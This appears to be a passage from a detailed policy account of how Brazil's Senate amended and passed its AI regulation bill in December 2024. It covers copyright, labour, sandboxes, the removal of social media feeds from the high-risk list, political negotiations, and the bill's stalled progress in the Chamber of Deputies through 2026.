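Senators proposed twelve amendments on copyright in the last week of committee work. Gomes accepted one in full, Efraim Filho's Amendment 191. He partly accepted seven (151, 159, 162, 185, 187, 192 and 194) and rejected four. Gomes does not specify in his opinion what Amendment 191 changed. He explains the accepted and partly accepted amendments together, as an attempt to balance the affected sectors' interests without unduly restricting copyright. Partial acceptance could mean very little. Marcos Rogério's Amendment 151, for example, would have removed copyright from the bill altogether, but the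 copyright section stayed.

Marcos Rogério said he agreed with protecting authors but not with doing it in this bill. Brazil already has a copyright statute, and he feared that courts would have to choose between that more specialised law and the newer AI law. He proposed changing the copyright statute through a separate urgent bill, which Congress could pass at the same time as the AI law. He did not press the point in committee.

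The danger of conflict is real, though the text reduces it by using the copyright statute's rules on collective management and reciprocity. His alternative also had a risk for artists, because the AI law could take effect without any rules on payment if the separate bill stalled.

Brasil de Fato reported that Google, Meta and the National Confederation of Industry resisted the whole bill. Data Privacy Brasil, a research and advocacy group, accused traditional industry and the large platforms of trying to remove the copyright rules. In copyright disputes, AI developers generally argue that training extracts patterns from works without republishing them, that negotiating with millions of owners is impractical, and that a country that requires payment for training will lose investment to countries that don't.

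Gomes's text partly addresses the practical objection, since owners can negotiate collectively and smaller companies can pay less. The concern about investment is harder to dismiss, because if the payment rule does not cover models trained abroad, Brazilian developers could pay for material that foreign competitors use for free.

### What remained for workers

The section on work contains guidelines for public policy and gives workers no new individual rights. The ANPD, the sector regulators and the CRIA must develop these guidelines with the Ministry of Labour. Their aims are to reduce job losses and other harm to workers, improve health and safety, strengthen collective bargaining, and encourage continuous training. The training aim came from Amendment 53, by Fabiano Contarato, which Gomes partly accepted. Another article requires public authorities to run programmes to retrain workers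 affected by AI and help them find new jobs.

Humberto Costa wanted stronger protections for workers. He told the committee on 5 December that some people who work through apps already lose their accounts without knowing why. Once software runs personnel departments, he said, an algorithm could select only white candidates or dismiss someone for the smallest slip. He called human review of such decisions elementary. His Amendment 180 and Rogério Carvalho's Amendment 188 would have guaranteed human review of automated dismissals and disciplinary penalties. By contrast, Marcos Rogério's Amendment 152 would have deleted the guidelines as excessive bureaucracy.

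Gomes rejected all three. He said the text already offered minimum guarantees and only guided public policy, so that the executive branch could develop it further. He considered the executive the right place for the debate.

A dismissed worker would still have some protection, because systems that decide on dismissals are on the high-risk list and so the general rights to an explanation and human review apply. But the right to review is conditional, and without the guarantee proposed in the two amendments, employers could more easily argue that a human review is not feasible.

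Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) criticised the November text for setbacks in workers' fundamental rights, citing the constitution's promise to protect workers against automation. The group still supported Gomes's report. It had ties to the bill through one of its founders, Bruno Bioni, who sat on the jurists' commission that wrote the original draft and whom Gomes had thanked by name on 28 November.

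### Sandboxes, startups and data centres

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company tests an innovative system for a limited time under relaxed rules. The ANPD and the sector regulators must promote these trials, and can set them up themselves or approve companies' requests. They can suspend rules that fall within their own powers, and limit or stop a trial to protect people's rights and safety. Small companies, startups and research institutions get priority access. Participants remain liable for any harm they cause to others. The ANPD supported sandboxes in its analysis, provided that their purpose was responsible innovation.

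Sector regulators must also set separate criteria for small companies and startups that help develop Brazil's technology industry. These criteria take account of the number of people affected and the impact on competition, so a startup with ten employees and millions of users might not get lighter treatment.

The SIA can simplify the rules for other projects, including scientific research, public-interest projects and partnerships between government and business. Open formats and standards also qualify, unless they are high-risk. Two articles cover these formats and standards, but only one also excludes those that fall under the general-purpose AI rules.

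Companies can write codes of good practice and form non-profit associations to regulate themselves. An association can set technical standards and certification models, but it must follow the SIA's binding rules and cannot restrict competition. Sector regulators approve the codes, and a company that joins a code can cite this as evidence of good faith if it faces a penalty. Gomes also accepted four amendments that removed the designated AI officer from the text, which left companies more freedom over their internal organisation.

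Gomes said that Brazil's clean energy and geopolitical position could attract data centres, and Carlos Viana, the committee's chair, added that the country has no earthquakes. But the text only allows governments to encourage sustainable data centres with high computing capacity, and does not itself provide money or tax relief.

Viana's Amendment 155 went further, proposing special free zones for AI data centres where companies could import equipment without paying tax. Gomes rejected it because cheap imports could discourage Brazilian equipment manufacturers. The rejection may have hurt local AI companies, which would have benefited from cheaper computing.

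## Delays, concessions, the Senate vote and the Chamber of Deputies

Carlos Viana, the committee's chair, hoped that the Senate would pass the bill in mid-July 2024. The Senate passed it in December, after Gomes had given up most of its rules on social networks. By August 2026, the Chamber of Deputies had still not voted on it.

### The vote that Viana called off

After Gomes read his report on 18 June, committee members took time to study it, and Marcos Pontes obtained three more days of hearings. At the 4 July meeting, transcribed in Senado Federal's *20ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), Viana set the committee's vote for 9 July and said Pacheco wanted a vote in the week of the 15th.

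By then opponents were calling the bill a form of censorship. Gomes spent part of the meeting explaining that the committee was not voting on the "fake news" bill in the Chamber, the new electoral code or the general law on regulatory agencies. He also argued that having no AI law was the worst kind of regulation, because a few people could then give orders to everyone else.

On 9 July Marcos Rogério opened with a point of order, arguing that the committee had lacked a quorum on 4 July. Viana rejected it but then called off the vote. According to the Senado Federal transcript, he accused some politicians of raising fears of censorship to make money on social media, and said the Senate was no place for that kind of circus. He also said that if 1% or 2% of the text was in doubt, the committee should remove it to save the rest, which is roughly what Gomes did in December.

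At the meeting, Izalci Lucas cited a report by the National Confederation of Industry (CNI) to argue that the bill would make innovation harder. He said startups could do the same work from other countries over the internet, and that Brasscom, which represents technology companies, and other associations shared these concerns. He thought an AI bill should not cover disinformation, and suspected that the Supreme Court and the electoral court were behind the hurry.

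Viana answered that a confederation, which he declined to name, had presented ten points, and that the committee had met nine but the tenth had become a controversy. He was replying to Izalci, so he presumably meant the CNI. Gomes made the same complaint about an unnamed institution, which he said had then published a note attacking all the committee's work. On 4 July he had already said that reopening points after agreeing on them was stalling or a "boycott". Neither man said what the tenth point was, so the count doesn't show whether the committee had met industry's main demand.

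Gomes had been making concessions to particular industries for weeks. The high-risk list in the July text no longer included systems that assess people's capacity to take on debt, a change made in response to an amendment by Viana. The text also narrowed the entry on critical infrastructure and let companies use internationally recognised standards to regulate themselves. Gomes said he wanted to avoid putting whole sectors under the stricter rules.

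By 5 December Gomes was thanking the banks' federation, the São Paulo industry federation and a private health confederation for their support. He said the CNI had indicated "convergence" with the text and made some recommendations. Business groups were much more supportive than in July, though Brasil de Fato still counted the CNI, Google and Meta among those resisting the bill.

Gomes also had a practical reason to accept the delay. He told the committee that the opposition, and later the government, had had enough votes to push the bill through. But a text passed in July would have gone into the recess and then sat in the Chamber. He cited a bill on video-on-demand services that the Senate had approved unanimously and that was stalled there. He counted about ten such bills, and said that sending more was useless without a minimum agreement between the two houses.

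### What happened to the social media feed

Gomes had already named recommendation systems, the programs that decide which posts a social network shows each user, among the uses of AI that worried him. His text classed them as high-risk when they distributed content on a large scale. On 4 July he narrowed this entry to systems that could pose relevant risks to the principles on which the law is founded.

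The November version still listed recommendation systems as high-risk, so social networks would have had to assess how their feeds affected rights, keep records and test for discriminatory bias. Users could have asked why the system showed them a post and contested the result.

On 5 December Gomes deleted the entry. He accepted Amendments 165, from Mecias de Jesus, and 183, from Izalci, and part of Marcos Rogério's Amendment 153. The network would now have only the bill's general duties, such as telling people that they are interacting with AI and respecting their privacy. The Senado Federal transcript records four other changes that day:

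- He removed risks to information integrity, free expression, the democratic process and political pluralism from the grounds on which regulators can add high-risk uses.
- He removed Article 31, which tied generative AI to information integrity, free expression and access to information.
- He added Article 77, from Marcos Rogério's Amendment 157, to prevent interpretations of the law that restrict free expression.
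- He added Article 78, on periodic reviews of the law.

The first change would prevent regulators from putting recommendation systems back on the list because of their effect on public debate, which they could have done if Gomes had only deleted the entry. They would now need another ground, such as harm to children.

Gomes said he deleted the old entry because it was too generic and its imprecision could harm important sectors and fundamental rights, including free expression. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't explain why he deleted the entry instead of tightening it, as he had done in July. He also rejected two amendments that would have kept or reworded it. The need for opposition votes probably explains the deletion better than the drafting problem does.

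### The argument over "information integrity"

Marcos Rogério objected mainly to the idea that the law should protect the reliability, accuracy and consistency of information. He asked who would decide what was reliable or accurate, and said such vague words allowed any interpretation and any kind of control. He said Brazil had recently given a government body the job of judging disinformation, and called this a kind of "ministry of truth" that the bill could reinforce. The Supreme Court was considering the 2014 internet law at the time, and he insisted that only elected representatives could legitimately regulate such matters.

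Humberto Costa called this an artificial disagreement. He said the bill dealt with the companies that produce AI, and that the people who spread false stories were a separate matter. If someone pays for a system and asks it to write an article, he argued, the information in the article should be true. Rogério Carvalho had argued in July that integrity was the bill's most important issue, because AI would increasingly guide society and an unreliable system would distort everything that followed. His concern covered scientific articles and research as well as politics.

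The two sides were partly talking about different provisions. Costa's example concerns generative AI, so it supports keeping Article 31 but does little to justify the entry on social media feeds, which mostly rank what other people have written. Marcos Rogério's objection is strongest against the power to add high-risk uses, because a regulator could have used that power to create new legal duties based on its view of what counts as reliable information. The objection is weaker against the feed entry, since a company can assess a ranking program's effects without anyone ruling on whether each post is true.

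Marcos Rogério told the committee that the text he objected to was gone, but Gomes had kept some of it. The term "information integrity" remains among the bill's foundations and definitions and in the article on reporting serious incidents, though few duties are attached to it.

Civil-society groups were unhappy even before these changes. Data Privacy Brasil had called the November text a retreat, although that version still covered social media feeds. Even so, Gomes named the Direitos na Rede coalition among his supporters on 5 December. The groups seem to have preferred a weakened law to none.

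### The deal between government and opposition

Rogerio Marinho, the opposition leader in the Senate, had divided the work among opposition members on the committee. Izalci and Pontes dealt with technology, and Marcos Rogério with free expression. In the floor debate of 5 December, transcribed in Senado Federal's *174ª Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária* (2024), Marinho said he and Marcos Rogério had been working on the text with Gomes until minutes before the committee voted.

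The opposition got the changes on social media and information integrity, while the Lula government's allies got a bill they could send to the full Senate with its copyright chapter intact. Neither side treated this as final at first. Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, announced he would contest Amendments 153 and 157 on the floor, and Marcos Rogério said he would raise copyright again there.

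They could have done so through a *destaque*, a request for a separate vote on one amendment or one part of a bill. Marinho proposed seeking a procedural agreement with Jaques Wagner, the government's leader in the Senate. By 10 December there was an agreement that everyone would withdraw their requests. When Carlos Portinho asked on the floor whether this meant all of them, Gomes confirmed that it did.

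The government's allies thus stopped trying to restore the rules on social media, and the opposition stopped trying to remove the copyright rules. Each side had something to lose if the Senate voted on these points separately. Costa said he would have liked social networks on the high-risk list, but that having no separate votes would be very good because it would protect copyright.

One proposal had support from both sides of the usual division. Rogério Carvalho, of the Workers' Party, wanted to classify large-scale content distribution as high-risk where children were likely to use the service, and Damares Alves, a conservative senator, supported him. Gomes had rejected a similar amendment in committee because the text already banned AI systems for producing child sexual abuse material, a much narrower protection.

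Carvalho's party withdrew its request for a separate vote on 10 December. Damares said supporters of the amendment had come under a lot of pressure that day. She accepted the outcome because Flávio Arns's PL 2628, a bill on children's safety online, was already in the Chamber. That bill became law in September 2025.

### Two votes without a count

The committee approved Gomes's text on the morning of 5 December by symbolic vote, in which the chair asks those in favour to stay as they are and nobody counts the votes. Rodrigues later called the result unanimous. Just before the vote, Viana said on behalf of all the committee's senators that only people who manipulate false news fail to defend the integrity of information, although Marcos Rogério had just spent several minutes attacking that concept.

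Pacheco wanted the full Senate to vote the same day, but senators who had not sat on the committee objected. Jorge Seif said he needed to read the changes, and Plínio Valério complained that only 51 senators were registered as present. Rodrigues replied that some of them were stalling because they wanted no regulation. The Senate approved urgent treatment for the bill, and Pacheco moved the vote to Tuesday, 10 December.

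Gomes took the complaints as a good sign. He said that if both sides came to the floor sufficiently annoyed, both had achieved their aim. He also claimed that 70% of the colleagues who had questioned him or passed on news about the bill since the day before had got it wrong.

On 10 December Eduardo Girão, of the Novo party, asked for one more debate before the vote. He proposed eleven speakers, all from business or technology organisations, including the CNI, Brasscom and the data centre association. Pacheco refused, citing the earlier hearings and a debate on the Senate floor in June. Gomes said the organisations had already spoken at least five times and could speak again while the bill was in the Chamber.

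Senators had filed 45 more amendments, numbered 200 to 244. One senator withdrew 14 of their own, and Gomes recommended rejecting the other 31. Most of them reopened old disputes. Amendment 201 would have removed information integrity from the text altogether, and 217 would have put internet platforms back on the high-risk list. Amendment 230 would have deleted the chapter on the rights of affected people, and 235 would have replaced the bill with a 16-article bill.

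Gomes made one last change after Esperidião Amin pointed out that a senator's bill could not create the SIA, the planned network of regulators, because under the constitution only the president can propose creating new public bodies. Amin had also joked that the SIA looked like a newborn Big Brother, "naked, toothless and an atheist". Gomes reworded the text so that it only authorises the executive to create the SIA. This may protect the law from a constitutional challenge, but it also means that much of the supervision described in the bill depends on a later decision by the government.

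Amin also wanted a list of uses that would not count as high-risk, such as preparatory tasks. Gomes said he accepted these suggestions, and Amin described them as advice the government could accept or reject.

According to the Senado Federal transcript, Gomes said at the end of his opinion on the amendments that the bill belonged neither to the left nor to the right. He said lawyers, doctors and academics, like authors, deserve payment when others profit from their work. He expected the Senate to discuss the text again in the first half of 2025.

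Girão spoke at length against the bill. He thought the Senate was rushing and called the vague high-risk category "disguised censorship". He also warned that bureaucracy would drive investment to other countries and said the bill would prohibit the mining of public data. The last claim is overstated, because the bill has an exception for research institutions and lets companies pay for protected works.

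The Senate then passed the bill, again by symbolic vote. Hamilton Mourão, Cleitinho and Girão recorded their objections. Without a count, it is unclear how many other senators had doubts.

### The bill in the Chamber

The bill reached the Chamber in March 2025 and went to a special committee. Its rapporteur is Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a Progressistas (PP) deputy for the north-eastern state of Paraíba. If the deputies approve the Senate's text unchanged, it goes to the president to sign or veto, but any amendments must go back to the Senate.

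This gives the Chamber a reason to negotiate first, and its president, Hugo Motta, has made an agreement with the Senate a condition for voting. He postponed the vote on 9 June 2026, and Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported that progress depended on prior talks with the Senate. Ribeiro was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. Fifteen months after the bill arrived, the deputies still had no final text and no agreement of the kind Gomes had called for in July 2024.

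At a conference in Lisbon in early June, Ribeiro argued for a "living law" on AI, as PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026) reported. The phrase resembles Gomes's wish for a law with some parts that can change. Two weeks later, according to Sobreira's *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* (2026), Ribeiro asked Congress to prioritise a separate bill on incentives for data centres and ruled out adding those incentives to the AI bill. Gomes had likewise kept Viana's tax-free zones for data centres out of the Senate text.

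In July the vote was postponed again, until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) described companies as facing strict new demands from the electoral court for the 2026 campaign while still lacking a general law. This is close to what Gomes had warned about, since a court was setting rules on AI before Congress had passed any general ones. On 25 August, with the campaign under way, Ribeiro was still the bill's rapporteur, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026).

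Gomes has no formal role while the bill is in the Chamber. If it comes back with amendments, the Senate will need a rapporteur for them. Gomes could take the job again, but the Senate does not have to choose him.
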